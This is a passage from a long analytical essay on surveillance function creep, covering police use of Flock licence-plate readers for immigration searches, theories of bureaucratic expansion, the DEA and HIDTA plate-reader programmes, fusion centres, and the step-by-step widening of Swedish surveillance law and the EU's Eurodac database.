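Flock requires officers to enter a reason for each search, and later added safeguards meant to restrict searches that use terms such as "immigration". These safeguards do not seem to have worked well. Florida's wildlife police made 38 immigration-related searches in January 2026, after Flock had introduced them, according to *Wildlife Conservation Police Are Searching Thousands of Flock Cameras for ICE* (2026), from the campaign site Ban the Cams.

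An officer can also avoid a restricted word by typing a different one. Chad Marlow of the ACLU told The Atlantic in November 2026 that officers had given reasons such as "investigation", "hehehe" and "LOL" (Wilkins, 2026, *ICE Is Spiking Its Use of Flock Cameras to Apprehend Immigrants*). Flock's software evidently accepted them.

Some officers write vague log entries because they were advised to. A police intelligence centre in the Houston area, whose members include FBI and ICE staff, told officers to be "as vague as permissible", according to 404 Media's *Police Told to Be ‘as Vague as Permissible’*. The centre said it was concerned that people could use released logs to retaliate against the police. 404 Media reports that the warning reached police in several states and that the FBI and the Justice Department passed it on. Vague entries make it harder for supervisors and journalists to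 spot improper searches, which lowers L for anyone who might make one.

### Immigration hotlists

Hotlists let police search for vehicles without typing a query. Flock's software compares each passing plate with these lists of wanted vehicles and alerts the local police when it finds a match. Many of the lists come from the National Crime Information Center, an FBI database, and cover subjects such as stolen vehicles and missing people.

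*Are Your Local Police Using Flock Safety ALPRs to Scan for Immigrants?* (Maass, 2026) describes a list called "Immigration Violator", to which only ICE can add records. Some of its entries rest on administrative warrants, which ICE agents issue without a judge. The list also includes people deported for drug trafficking or serious violent crimes. A police department turns the list on by selecting it from a drop-down menu, and each plate ICE adds after that costs the department almost nothing.

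Thirteen agencies had answered EFF's records requests when the article came out in June 2026. Some had turned the list on and others had left it off. The police in Sparks, Nevada, were using it even though their public web page listed immigration enforcement as a prohibited use of the cameras. Flock told EFF that the FBI sends the lists and does not see the resulting alerts. ICE does not receive the alerts either, but a local department can call ICE when it gets one.

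### Flock's replies and proposed limits

Flock's main defence is that its customers control their own data. The company told Koebler that two agencies can share data only if both opt in, and that it keeps a permanent log of searches so that city leaders can audit them. According to its website, sharing with federal agencies is off by default. In November 2026 a spokesperson said Flock was the only major supplier of plate readers without a contract with the Department of Homeland Security, which oversees ICE.

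These statements appear to be accurate, but they concern direct access, and ICE was getting its data through local officers. A city can choose whether to share its records, but it has little control over why distant police officers search them. The logs worked as Flock said they would, allowing outsiders to discover the searches. 404 Media reports that Flock has since sharply reduced the information in the logs. Flock also advised customers to turn off nationwide lookup after logs became public, according to *Flock Tells Customers to Disable Nationwide Lookup*, an article on van Pelt's site, HaveIBeenFlocked.

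Some members of Congress want to restore a legal barrier to these searches. Representative Keith Self, a Texas Republican, has introduced a bill that would require federal agencies to get a warrant before they access data of this kind, according to The Week's *Tools of surveillance*. Such a rule would affect the searches in the Danville log only if it also covered local officers who search at a federal agency's request. In late October 2026, about three dozen politicians wrote to ICE's acting director objecting to what they called the quiet expansion of a federal surveillance system.

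### Opportunity without a motive

Data that is easy to search gives officials an opportunity to widen a system's use, but not a reason to. If V is zero, no fall in m will lead to a search. The Danville log offers some support for this objection. Searches that mentioned ICE occurred under both President Biden and President Trump, but every search that gave "immigration" as its reason came after Trump's inauguration in January 2025. Searching was about as easy for an officer in December as in February, but the federal government's demand for deportations had changed a great deal.

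The evidence is weaker than it looks, because officers may partly have changed the words they typed. Police were also gaining opportunity and motive at the same time. A former senior ICE official told the Washington Examiner that local police were sharing Flock data before Trump took office, and that the practice grew as more departments signed contracts with Flock and formal agreements to help ICE.

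Comparing places has similar problems. The Examiner reports that state troopers in Texas and Florida willingly help ICE, while police in places such as New York and Seattle will not run plates for it. The searches would cost about the same everywhere, so m cannot explain the difference. But local rules bar police in those cities from working with ICE, and these rules both raise L and reflect a different motive. The contrast is also incomplete in New York State, where the privacy group S.T.O.P. (2026) documented ICE-related searches by police in Nassau County and three other places.

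ICE was interested in plate readers before the Flock searches, so easy access to Flock's cameras did not create that interest. ICE was already using a database run by Flock's competitor Motorola in 2019, as Stanley (2025) points out in *I’m Hearing About More Pushback Against Flock*.

A better test would follow a department whose search costs changed, for example because it lost access to national lookup, while its immigration policy stayed the same. Until then, low cost explains why police run so many searches for minor purposes better than it explains why they turned to immigration. Low cost was still necessary for many of the immigration searches. The Florida trooper can check a driver's habits for ICE during a phone call, but he would hardly have done the same favour if it had required a $6,600 day of covert pursuit.

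## Agencies that widen their missions

Even when searches cost little, an agency needs a reason to want a new use for a monitoring system. One common explanation is that government agencies want to grow, and a monitoring system gives them a way to take on more work. Scholars have debated this explanation since the 1960s, mostly without considering monitoring, and they disagree about whether agencies want new tasks at all.

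### Downs and Niskanen on growth

Anthony Downs argued in *Inside Bureaucracy* (1967) that government bureaus inherently tend to expand. A growing bureau can promote its staff faster, so it attracts and keeps ambitious people. Its leaders gain power, income and prestige. Growth also reduces internal disputes, because one division can get more without another getting less.

Downs thought some officials push harder for expansion than others. In his terms, "climbers" want promotion, "zealots" are devoted to a particular policy, and "conservers" mainly want to keep what they have. Conservers tend to take over as a bureau ages and its growth slows. On this view, the staff of a monitoring programme will look for new uses while it is young and mostly defend its existing uses once it is old.

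William Niskanen, an economist who had worked at the Pentagon, turned the idea into a mathematical model in *Bureaucracy and Representative Government* (1971). He assumed that officials try to get the largest budget they can, because their salaries, reputation and power tend to rise with it. The legislature that funds a bureau knows how much it values the service, but not how cheaply the bureau could provide it. Since the bureau is the only supplier, it can make the legislature a take-it-or-leave-it offer for the whole package.

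Suppose a town's police want plate readers that cost $6,000 each. The first is worth $10,000 to the council, and every further camera is worth $100 less than the one before. After the 41st, each camera is worth less than it costs, so the council should stop there. Forty-one cameras are worth $328,000 and cost $246,000, which leaves the town $82,000 better off. But if the police make the council choose between 81 cameras and none, the council has no financial reason to refuse, because 81 cameras are worth $486,000 and cost the same, which leaves the town no better or worse off than with none. The police then get about twice the budget that would be best for the town.

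A new use makes each camera more valuable to the council. If it adds $1,000 to the value of every camera, the police can ask for 101 cameras and $606,000. The police in Niskanen's model therefore look only for uses that somebody will pay for.

The model depends on a council that cannot find out the price of a camera or insist on buying only 41. Niskanen later accepted that officials care less about the total budget than about its discretionary part, which is what remains after covering the minimum cost of their work. An agency with this motive would especially value income it can spend as it likes.

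### Wilson on autonomy

The political scientist James Q. Wilson argued in *Bureaucracy* (1989) that agencies often turn down chances to grow. Under J. Edgar Hoover, for example, the FBI stayed out of drug investigations for decades, although the work would have brought the bureau money and agents. Hoover feared that it would corrupt his staff.

Wilson thought that agency heads want autonomy more than size. They try to secure a task that no other agency performs and has steady political support. They avoid work that differs a lot from their core task or would divide their supporters, and they are wary of joint ventures, which give partners a say in how the agency operates. They welcome a bigger budget if it does not reduce their autonomy.

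| Theory | New uses that an agency should welcome | New uses that it should refuse |
|---|---|---|
| Downs | Those that bring staff and prestige, especially while the programme is young | Risky ones, once cautious officials are in charge |
| Niskanen | Those that a funder will pay for | Those that bring no money |
| Wilson | Those close to its core task and under its own control | Those that bring controversy or give partners a say |

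### The DEA's plate readers

The US Drug Enforcement Administration (DEA) began its plate reader programme near the Mexican border in about 2008. In May 2009 it opened the programme to all its staff and to federal, state and local police.

After the ACLU sued for records, the DEA sent it heavily redacted emails. In one from June 2010, an official wrote that the programme had to meet "its goals, of which asset forfeiture is primary". Asset forfeiture means taking cash, cars and other property that the police link to crime. The proceeds of federal forfeitures go into a Justice Department fund that pays for more law enforcement, and local police who help with a seizure can receive a share.

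DEA staff also wanted money from this fund for the plate readers. In April 2011 they were discussing what would happen if the fund's mid-year payment for the programme did not arrive. Cash found with the cameras' help could therefore pay for more cameras. This fits Niskanen's theory well, particularly his later version, because the fund's income depends on seizures as well as on what Congress votes.

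The emails are weaker evidence of function creep. Forfeiture was already a goal in 2010, when the DEA still called the programme a pilot, so it may have been one from the start. Taking traffickers' cash is also an ordinary part of the DEA's job, and the remark about the primary goal came from a single official.

The clearer change is in who may search the data and why. By 2024, the DEA had sharing agreements with more than 250 law enforcement agencies and regional hubs, according to its *Privacy Impact Assessment for the National License Plate Reader Program* (2024). Their officers can look up where cameras recorded a plate in the past 90 days, or set an alert for the next 30. They need a reasonable suspicion that the plate is linked to a crime, though not necessarily a drug crime. They can also search in connection with a traffic stop or a missing person.

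In a footnote, the DEA describes these other law enforcement purposes as "compatible" with the one for which it collected the data. European purpose limitation rules rely on the same word. The DEA, which runs the system, judged the compatibility itself, and the Justice Department's privacy office approved that judgement.

The DEA also planned to add cameras that Customs and Border Protection operates at border crossings. Some states have stricter rules than the system could follow, so the DEA was developing settings to match each state's laws. The settings would protect drivers in those states, but they would also let the DEA take in data that it could not previously accept.

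The DEA acknowledged that the system might one day include enough cameras to allow ongoing tracking of people's travels. It considered this risk mitigated, partly because its cameras covered so little of the country's four million miles of roads, but that reason weakens as more agencies join.

In EPIC's *Coalition letter regarding the Drug Enforcement Administration’s unauthorized National License Plate Reader* (2023), eleven civil liberties groups had asked the DEA to end the programme. They argued that Congress had given the DEA power to enforce drug laws, and that its duty to cooperate with local police did not authorise a national database for all kinds of policing. They also claimed that local agencies had "carte blanche" to use the data. This looks overstated, because the rules in the 2024 assessment require a reason for each search and provide for quarterly audits. But those rules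 do not limit searches to drug cases, which was the groups' main complaint.

The DEA shared more freely than Wilson's theory would predict. It did keep considerable control, since outside officers have to pass its checks and search through its portal. It also received its partners' images in return, and it seems to have let local police use the system for ordinary crimes in order to get that data. If so, the system's uses widened a lot with little change to the DEA's own mission.

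### Borrowing another agency's system

Suppose a town's water department starts using its meter readings to fine people who water their lawns during a drought. The department has widened the use of its own system, whereas a housing office that used the same readings would be borrowing another agency's.

An agency that widens its own system usually has to pay for the extra work and justify it to the people who oversee its budget. An agency that borrows another's system pays little more than the marginal cost of using it. If a councillor asked the housing office what surveillance equipment it owned, the answer would be none. The water department made the promises to residents, and the housing office may not feel bound by them.

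But an agency that borrows another's data can lose access without any say. When Pflugerville covered its cameras, hundreds of outside agencies lost access to the city's data at once. Koebler found that ICE was relying on local police to run immigration searches, which exposes it to the same risk.

Niskanen's model explains borrowing poorly, because borrowing brings an agency no budget and free access to other people's cameras weakens its case for buying its own. Wilson's theory better explains what borrowers do next. It predicts that agencies, because they dislike depending on others, will try to make their access harder to withdraw, for example by getting a written agreement or keeping their own copy of the data.

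### HIDTA's copies of local data

Congress set up the High Intensity Drug Trafficking Areas (HIDTA) programme in the 1980s. It gives grants to federal, state and local agencies that work together on drug cases. The White House's Office of National Drug Control Policy (ONDCP) oversees 33 regional HIDTAs, each with its own executive board.

Koebler (2026), in *How Cities Are Forced to Funnel License Plate Data*, used public records and court documents to report that HIDTAs have been gathering plate data from local police cameras and storing it on federal servers. Other federal, state and local agencies can search the data, even if they have no contract with the camera companies. Some of the data also goes to the DEA's programme.

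In Georgia, a city that wants license plate readers on state roadsides must first sign an agreement to send the readers' data to the federal High Intensity Drug Trafficking Areas program (HIDTA). Bot Mutiny's *Flock Plate Data Flows to Federal HIDTA Databases* (2026), a summary of Koebler's article, adds that the city of Brunswick found it could not put up its Axon cameras without such an agreement. Houston's HIDTA paid a contractor $306,800 to build and maintain a database that would combine images from several manufacturers' cameras.

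Wilson's theory would predict these arrangements when an agency relies on borrowed data and wants a secure supply. A city can switch off national lookup in Flock's software, but this may make little difference if its data also goes to a HIDTA. Stanley (2026) warns in *Are Police in Your Community Laundering License Plate Data* that HIDTA gives federal agencies another way to get data that communities thought they had restricted.

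The programme's awards give some idea of what its leaders value. In April 2026 ONDCP (2026) named Houston its HIDTA of the year. It praised Houston's plate reader platform, which brings together "all levels of law enforcement", and its pilot of a scheme against human trafficking that covered more than a third of the HIDTA programme. Human trafficking is a different crime from drug trafficking, so the White House's drug office rewarded one of its programmes for widening its mission.

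At the same ceremony, ONDCP honoured a financial manager whose changes had reduced the unspent money returned to the Treasury by 66%. Downs and Niskanen would both have expected an agency to value this. The award may also have been justified, because returned money cannot pay for the investigations Congress meant it to support.

The HIDTA records show that many agencies can search the data, but not how often anyone has searched it for something other than drugs. The evidence of wider access is therefore stronger than the evidence of wider use. A review that the research organisation MITRE completed in 2024 might help settle this. ONDCP has not published the review, according to *Following 404 Media Investigation, Senator Demands Info About White House's License Plate* (Koebler, 2026), and Senator Ron Wyden asked for its release in October 2026.

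It is also hard to tell which agency is responsible for the data, so an agency can shift responsibility to another more easily than if it had widened its own system. The DEA receives some of the data, but its lawyers told a court that the agency does not possess or control HIDTA's records. A sheriff's office in North Carolina said all its plate data was in the Houston HIDTA's database.

### Fusion centres

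A fusion centre is an office where police and other public agencies pool and analyse information. States began setting them up after the attacks of 11 September 2001, because the agencies that might have stopped the attacks had not shared what they knew. More than 40 centres existed by January 2008, when the Congressional Research Service's *Fusion Centers* described how their missions had changed.

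Many of the earliest centres dealt only with terrorism. By 2008, fewer than 15% of the centres the researchers interviewed still did. A little over 40% handled all crimes, and about as many handled both all crimes and "all hazards", which could include hurricanes and other natural disasters. The GAO, Congress's auditing arm, also found that most of the centres it contacted had broad missions. According to CBS News, GAO auditors identified only two that focused solely on counterterrorism, in Kansas and Rhode Island.

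The directors gave the Congressional Research Service several reasons for the change. Some thought the whole country was moving towards broader missions and felt they had to keep up. Others said local police would not take part in a centre focused on terrorism, because they were more worried about gangs, drugs and street crime. One centre said a wider mission let it apply for more kinds of grants.

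Only the reason about grants directly supports Niskanen. Downs could cite the researchers' warning that, without further attacks, centres might struggle to prove their worth when state budgets were tight. A centre that also helped to solve burglaries would be easier to justify.

Wilson's theory fits best, although he thought agencies would be wary of joint ventures, and a fusion centre is one. Most centres grew out of state police intelligence units, which were used to dealing with crime but new to terrorism. Taking on all crimes brought them back to their core work and won the support of local police. Most also had no separate legal authority and relied on the laws that governed the state police, so their mandates already covered ordinary crime, even though the public had accepted the centres as a defence against terrorism.

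In October 2012 a Senate subcommittee published an investigation of the fusion centres' output. Its staff had reviewed more than 600 reports that centres sent to the Department of Homeland Security over about a year. The department had published 386 unclassified reports, and only 94 of those had any connection to terrorism. One centre had written up a Muslim community group's list of recommended books, according to Security Magazine's *Senate Report Investigates Costly DHS Fusion Centers*. The department could not say how much federal money had gone to the centres, and government estimates ranged from under $300 million to $1.4 billion.

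The department replied that the investigation was outdated and inaccurate and ignored the benefits to local governments. According to the ACLU's *Senate Homeland Security Committee Misses the Mark*, the subcommittee's parent committee also rejected the findings and credited the centres with a significant role in many recent terrorism cases. The investigators had looked only at reports sent to Washington, so they may have missed useful work that stayed within a state. But if the main benefits were local, they were not the reason people had accepted the centres.

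Later audits did not resolve the dispute. In 2010 the GAO asked the department to set standard measures of what the centres achieved, and the department was still reporting on this work in October 2013. In a later audit, the GAO reported that states had wrongly labelled about $60 million of projects as fusion centre spending in 2012. Without reliable spending figures, it is hard to check whether centres that widened their missions received larger budgets, which would be the most direct test of Niskanen's theory.

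### Did others ask for the wider mission?

A rival explanation is that agencies took on more because elected and local officials wanted them to. The evidence from fusion centres fits this fairly well. The Congressional Research Service called them largely a state-led grassroots movement, and in a 2006 survey governors' security advisers ranked developing one as their third priority. Several centres said that Hurricane Katrina in 2005 had influenced their interest in natural disasters. Even the DEA official who called forfeiture the primary goal mentioned multiple requests from state and local police to connect their own plate readers.

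These requests came from both elected officials and police. A governor who asks for a fusion centre has to face voters, but a police chief who asks to join the DEA's network may want it for the same reasons as the DEA, and does not necessarily speak for the residents whose cars it records. If most of the demand comes from other police agencies, the rival explanation adds more agencies with a motive to expand and offers little evidence of public consent.

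Agencies can also create the demand they later cite. *The Senate Report on Fusion Center Fails to Ask or Answer* (emptywheel, 2012) quotes Riegle, a former homeland security official, who told Senate investigators that he had promoted access to local information because "it was a selling point to the Feds". He said it was not really a principal reason for the federal government to support fusion centres. Many centres were already running when Congress first recognised them in law in 2007.

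A willing legislature is also consistent with Niskanen's model, in which a bureau gets a larger budget only if its funder values the new use. Separating the two explanations requires knowing who first proposed the use, and whether the legislature would have chosen as much of it if it had known the real costs. For most of these programmes, the published records lack the detail to answer either question.

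The three cases also cannot show how often agencies refuse new work, because the mission or the system widened in all of them. An agency that turns down a new use leaves little for auditors or journalists to find, so Wilson may be right about agencies in general even if the DEA and HIDTA look like exceptions.

The rival explanation is weakest in Georgia, where a state rule made cities send their plate-reader data to HIDTA, a federal drug programme. The state required this wider use, rather than the cities that bought the cameras. Brunswick wanted plate readers for its own streets, and to get them it had to send their data to HIDTA too.

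## Adjacent threats and legal precedents

An agency that wants to use a monitoring system for something new has to give a reason, and a new danger is often the most persuasive one. On this explanation, legislators first accept a system to deal with one threat. When a similar threat appears, officials propose extending the system to cover it and cite the existing law as precedent. After several extensions, the system may cover people its first supporters had promised to leave alone.

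### Higgs's ratchet

In *Crisis and Leviathan* (1987), the economist Robert Higgs described how emergencies enlarge governments, an argument he restated in *The Political Economy of Crisis Opportunism* (2009). In ordinary times, he argues, nearly every important proposal has organised opponents who can block or weaken it. A crisis overwhelms these opponents, because frightened people want the government to do something and few have a particular measure in mind. Officials then bring out plans they already had. Higgs describes the USA PATRIOT Act of 2001, for example, as mostly a collection of provisions the Justice Department had long sought.

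When a crisis fades, the government gives up some of its new powers. But people fight harder to keep a benefit than to win it, so those who gained from the emergency measures manage to save part of them. Suppose an index of a government's power stands at 100 and normally rises by one point a year. A crisis pushes it to 160, and ten years after the crisis began it has fallen to 130. Without the crisis it would have reached 110, so this ratchet effect has added 20 points.

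Higgs describes two ways of keeping emergency powers that resemble function creep. Officials can give an emergency body a new mission. The US War Finance Corporation, for example, steered capital to war industries during the First World War and then turned to financing exports to Europe. Officials can also redefine the threat. Higgs says American military leaders did this in 1945, when they faced huge budget cuts and immediately saw a need for large forces against the Soviet Union. The difficulty with this part of his theory is that a threat can be both convenient for an agency and real, and Higgs accepts that the Soviets threatened many Europeans and Asians.

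According to the Mercatus Center, Higgs also held that a crisis alone does not make a government grow permanently, because people's existing ideas can check or encourage that growth.

### Small steps and precedents

Higgs's theory explains sudden growth. Volokh, whose street camera example showed how one decision can make the next cheaper, also describes how the law can change through steps too small to provoke a fight. In *Small Change Tolerance Slippery Slopes (Reposted)*, on his blog The Volokh Conspiracy, he argues that people have little time for politics, so they ignore minor proposals or defer to politicians and experts they usually trust. He adds that journalists would rather cover something new than the sixth or seventh step in a series.

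Volokh concedes that small steps can also make change harder. If some voters oppose every tax increase, however small, a government may find it easier to raise a tax from 20% to 40% all at once than in ten small increases. Gradual change therefore works best where few people feel strongly about each step.

A precedent also helps because the justification for one decision may support a further one. Legislators can try to prevent this by justifying the first decision narrowly, but their successors may not find the distinction convincing. In *Judicial-Judicial Equality Slippery Slopes and the Extension of Precedent*, Volokh uses a court of nine judges to show how this can lead to a result that most of them opposed. His example concerns insults and free speech, but the same arithmetic applies to wiretapping. Suppose nine legislators are deciding whom the police may wiretap without suspecting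 them of a particular crime. They can choose nobody, only foreigners awaiting deportation, or anyone.

| Legislators | Order of preference | From nobody to foreigners | From foreigners to anyone | From nobody to anyone |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | Nobody, anyone, foreigners | No | Yes | No |
| 3 | Foreigners, nobody, anyone | Yes | No | No |
| 4 | Anyone, foreigners, nobody | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| **Votes in favour** | | **7** | **6** | **4** |

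In an example with nine legislators, a proposal to wiretap everyone fails by 4 votes to 5, but it passes easily in two steps, with foreigners covered first and everyone else added later. Two of the legislators dislike all such wiretapping but think singling out foreigners is worst, so they vote to extend it once it exists. Five of the nine would still rather wiretap nobody, but repeal fails if even one of them feels bound by the earlier decisions.

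Precedents may also change people's minds. In The Volokh Conspiracy's *Attitude-Altering Slippery Slopes*, Volokh suggests that when a rule is already law, people tend to assume the reasons behind it are sound, and then accept other proposals that rest on the same reasons.

### Sweden's refusals

Sweden's preventive surveillance laws began with the 1973 Terrorist Act, Naarttijärvi explains on Verfassungsblog. The act applied to foreigners whom Sweden wanted to deport as suspected members of terrorist organisations but could not send home because they would be in danger there. With a court order, the police could tap their phones to make sure that neither they nor their organisations engaged in terrorism while they stayed. In a typical year this affected zero to three people. Legislators acknowledged that the act departed from normal legal protections, and accepted it only because it covered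 so few people.

After the murder of Prime Minister Olof Palme in 1986, a parliamentary committee considered extending the act to Swedish citizens and to foreigners who did not face deportation. It rejected the extension in 1988 because the act required so little evidence. The committee could justify the existing exception only by Sweden's right to decide which foreigners may stay, and it called further exceptions "out of the question". A second inquiry also rejected wider preventive surveillance in 1989, although it recognised that terrorist attacks were frequent and spreading to new areas.

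A threat and a precedent are not enough to widen a system. Sweden had both and did not widen this one, even though its prime minister had recently been murdered and the 1973 act had been in force for about fifteen years.

### The 2007 act

After the attacks in the United States in 2001, Madrid in 2004 and London in 2005, the Swedish government proposed much of what the committees had refused. Its 2006 bill would let police tap phones, use hidden cameras and open mail to prevent certain serious crimes, before they had grounds to open a criminal investigation. The drafters started from a 1991 law that had succeeded the Terrorist Act. The authorities had applied that law only 32 times, and the government said it wanted the new one to reach a considerably larger group.

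According to Naarttijärvi, the government argued that its proposal was neither unprecedented nor a significant departure, which took "very skillful cherry-picking" from the earlier debates. Legislators had excused the first law because it was so narrow, but the government now cited it to support a much broader one. This is close to Volokh's account of precedent, although the old law did not oblige anyone to pass the new one.

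The bill also contains a clear argument from adjacent threats. The Security Police, Sweden's domestic security service, deal with terrorism, espionage and threats to the constitution. The government wanted the ordinary police to have the same preventive powers against criminal gangs that threatened officials, politicians and journalists. It argued against a sharp line between the two kinds of crime because the line can shift as a group's motives change. It cited the murder of a trade unionist and the car bombing of two journalists, both in 1999, as cases near the line. An appeal court, a district court and the judges' association accepted the new powers for the Security Police but opposed giving them to the ordinary police.

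Sweden's bill on covert room bugging had to wait out a period set by the constitution before parliament could pass it, according to *Vilande förslag om hemlig rumsavlyssning m.m*, a report by parliament's justice committee (Justitieutskottet). The resulting act was temporary, but the government proposed extending it to the end of 2012 in *Förlängning av lagen om hemlig rumsavlyssning* (2010), and to the end of 2013 in *Fortsatt giltighet av de tidsbegränsade lagarna om hemliga tvångsmedel* (2011). By the 2014–15 session, the committee was backing a proposal to make it permanent, in *Hemliga tvångsmedel mot allvarliga brott*.

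That a temporary power became permanent is consistent with Higgs's ratchet theory. But in his theory, powers shrink somewhat after the crisis, and the powers in the 2007 act did not shrink at all.

### Wider purposes and weaker safeguards

In 2012 a new law gave Swedish law enforcement agencies access to historical communications metadata, including where a phone had been. The law required no specific degree of suspicion, only that the data could be of "particular importance" in preventing or detecting a crime that carried a prison sentence of two years or more. The agencies also approved their own requests. The government argued that courts were less suited to approving them because intelligence work, unlike a criminal case, does not have two opposing sides. Naarttijärvi suspects that the government simply expected courts to hinder the agencies.

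The 2015 change reduced the evidence that the police needed under the 2007 act. Before then, they had to have "particular reasons to assume" that a specific person would commit one of the listed crimes. An evaluation found that they could rarely meet this requirement, and that when they could, they usually had enough evidence to open an ordinary investigation. Since 2015 they have needed to show only a significant risk that the person will commit such a crime. If the person belongs to or supports an organisation that poses this risk, the police need only show that he may be likely to support its criminal activities.

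The act's purpose stayed much the same, so this was a safeguard rollback. It mattered because the 1988 committee had cited weak evidence requirements as the reason for its refusal. In 2006 the government had reassured critics by rejecting a draft that would have let police tap any member of a suspect organisation. The 2015 version still requires some suspicion of the individual, but much less than before.

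Signals intelligence followed a similar course. In 2008 Sweden allowed its signals intelligence agency, the FRA, to collect communications from fibre-optic cables that cross the border. After a public outcry, the government promised to keep this military intelligence separate from police work. The police and the Security Police could receive relevant reports but could not direct the collection.

In 2013 the Swedish police gained the power to direct signals intelligence gathering by the FRA, Sweden's signals intelligence agency, towards matters that interested them. To compensate, the law barred them from receiving intelligence on matters under criminal investigation. The government came to regard this barrier as impractical, because the FRA would have to stop reporting on a planned terrorist attack as soon as the police had enough evidence to open an investigation. In 2019 Sweden replaced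 the barrier with a looser rule. The police may now receive the intelligence but may not use it in criminal investigations, and they should generally keep it from the investigators.

Naarttijärvi discusses all the signals intelligence changes as safeguard rollbacks. The 2013 change seems closer to function creep, because it let the police use a foreign intelligence system for their own needs.

| Year | Change | Type |
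|---|---|---|
| 2007 | Preventive surveillance of people who do not face deportation | Wider purpose |
| 2012 | Access to past metadata for preventing and detecting crime | Wider purpose, with no court approval |
| 2013 | Police power to direct signals intelligence | Wider purpose |
| 2015 | Lower threshold of suspicion | Safeguard rollback |
| 2019 | Police access to signals intelligence during investigations | Safeguard rollback |
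| 2019 | Approval of metadata requests by prosecutors | Stronger safeguard |

The last change followed a ruling by the EU's Court of Justice that required approval by a court or another independent authority. Naarttijärvi is unsure whether prosecutors are independent enough, but they are at least separate from the police.

The terrorism laws were later extended to gangs, as the 2006 bill had foreshadowed. Naarttijärvi (2021), in *The ‘Ketchup Effect’*, reports that the leader of the opposition compared organised crime to terrorism after the killing of a famous rapper, and that the government set up an inquiry into using preventive powers against gangs. The police have been able to use the powers this way since October 2023. Under a 2026 amendment in the Svensk författningssamling, Sweden's statute book, a permit can be based partly on a significant risk that murder or kidnapping will be committed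 within an organisation or group.

Legislators still use expiry dates. A 2025 amendment in the Svensk författningssamling sets three newer sections of the act to lapse at the end of September 2028. If parliament renews them, they will follow the same path as the original act.

### Eurodac

Eurodac, the European Union's asylum fingerprint database, also widened in steps. According to the law professor Steve Peers (2024), the EU created it under a 2000 regulation to support its Dublin rules, which determine which country must handle an asylum claim. National authorities take the fingerprints of asylum seekers and people who cross the border irregularly. The system compares them to show whether an asylum seeker has already applied in, or entered through, another country.

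The 2013 regulation also let police forces and Europol, the EU's police agency, search the data under certain conditions. Fingerprints collected to allocate asylum claims could now help to investigate crimes, a clear widening of purpose. But the regulation made the database less intrusive in one respect, by cutting the storage period for irregular border crossers from two years to 18 months.

The 2024 regulation went much further. Its purposes include controlling irregular migration, protecting children, identifying people and supporting the EU's visa and travel authorisation systems. It adds facial images, lowers the minimum age from 14 to 6, and extends the storage period for irregular border crossers to five years. Countries must also store data on people found staying illegally. Previously, they could check these people's fingerprints against Eurodac but not keep them there. In the terms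 used for Sweden, the new purposes are function creep and the longer storage is a safeguard rollback.

The European Commission first proposed these changes in 2016, in response to what Peers calls the perceived refugee crisis. It argued that Eurodac should serve immigration control generally, and that data on young children would help trace their parents if they became separated. By 2020 its main argument was that Eurodac had to be consistent with other new asylum laws, which made those laws a reason to extend the database without any new threat.

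Peers finds many of the reasons for the changes to Eurodac inadequate. The Commission did not carry out an impact assessment, and another EU database already helped countries return migrants. The regulation also covers people who receive temporary protection in future emergencies. The EU has used that scheme only for people fleeing the war in Ukraine, and in practice it has not applied the Dublin rules to them. Eurodac will therefore cover a group for whom its original purpose may not matter.

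The regulation has applied since 12 June 2026. eu-LISA (2026), the agency that runs Eurodac, described that day's launch as a first phase, which also included components that connect EU databases. Reuters reported in *EU asylum database malfunctions on migration pact launch day* (2026) that Eurodac malfunctioned during an update that day and that, according to Dutch immigration authorities, it had not been fully operational beforehand. The wider mandate took effect before the system was working properly, so it is too early to tell how much authorities will use Eurodac for the new purposes.

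### What changed after 2001

The Swedish refusals show that a threat and an available precedent were not enough to widen the law. The danger to Sweden itself also does not explain the change of policy well. In the 2006 bill, the Security Police rated the risk of a terrorist attack directly against Sweden as limited, although they saw a higher risk to some other countries' interests there.

One difference was that Sweden would no longer be an exception. The bill listed Norway, Finland, Germany and several other European countries that already allowed preventive surveillance. Another was that the Security Police pressed for the powers and gave examples of cases in which they needed them. This supports the idea that agencies seek wider missions, but the 2001 attacks probably made legislators more willing to listen.

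Attitudes had also begun to change before 2001. A 1998 reform of Sweden's law on surveillance cameras gave more weight to preventing crime. The threat of terrorism after the 2001 attacks led to wider surveillance of communications but had little immediate effect on cameras. The inquiry into Sweden's preparedness for terrorism hardly discussed cameras, and their main expansion began only in 2018, largely in response to gang violence.

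Naarttijärvi attributes this to differences in whom people expected the surveillance to affect. The government presented the 2007 act as a measure against terrorists and criminals, and the act attracted little public attention. A year later, cable surveillance caused a minor parliamentary crisis because it could affect ordinary Swedes, many of whom were sharing files illegally. Cameras in public places also record everyone, but politicians could later present them as a measure for a few poor suburbs with gang violence. If he is right, an extension passes most easily when the public believes it will affect somebody else, and the similarity of the threats matters less.

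Defenders of the Swedish laws can reply that the threats were real. A man attempted to bomb Christmas shoppers in Stockholm in 2010, and an attacker drove a truck into people there in 2017. Police-designated "vulnerable areas" had eight times the national rate of deadly violence per capita. The old law also had gaps. The Security Police described a case in which they know that two people will plan a serious crime by phone, but the plan is still too vague to justify an investigation. The old law did not allow them to listen to the call that would reveal the plan.

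The 2007 act also included safeguards that required a court to approve the surveillance and let an independent representative appeal on behalf of the person under surveillance. In *Centrum för rättvisa v. Sweden* (2021), the European Court of Human Rights partly supported defenders of signals intelligence. According to Law and Pluralism's summary of the case, the court accepted that states may intercept communications in bulk and have wide discretion in responding to such threats. But it found shortcomings in Sweden's safeguards, including the lack of a clear rule on destroying intercepted material that contained no personal data.

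These arguments make a good case for some preventive surveillance, and the example of the phone call is hard to answer, but they do not show how well the powers worked. According to the 2006 bill, parliament had asked for a fuller account of what Sweden's existing secret surveillance achieved, because it could not scrutinise the surveillance properly without one. The government nevertheless concluded that the new powers would be effective, and argued that even a modest increase in crimes prevented could be extremely valuable.

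## Weak public visibility

Sweden's parliament voted on its surveillance laws, and anyone could read the bills, but many monitoring systems expand without a vote or a published text. Low visibility makes expansion easier for officials who already want a new use, because they no longer expect political consequences, but it doesn't give them a reason to want one.

In the example of the town's water meters, the benefits office's check on claimants would save $30,000 and cost $20,000 to run. Suppose a public row about it would cost the council the equivalent of $50,000 in lost trust and staff time. If residents were certain to find out, the check would cost $70,000 in all, and the council would drop it. If they had a one in ten chance of finding out, the row would cost $5,000 on average. The check would then cost $25,000 in all, less than it saved, and would look worthwhile. Secrecy would not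 make a check worth running if it saved nothing.

### Police patrols and fire alarms

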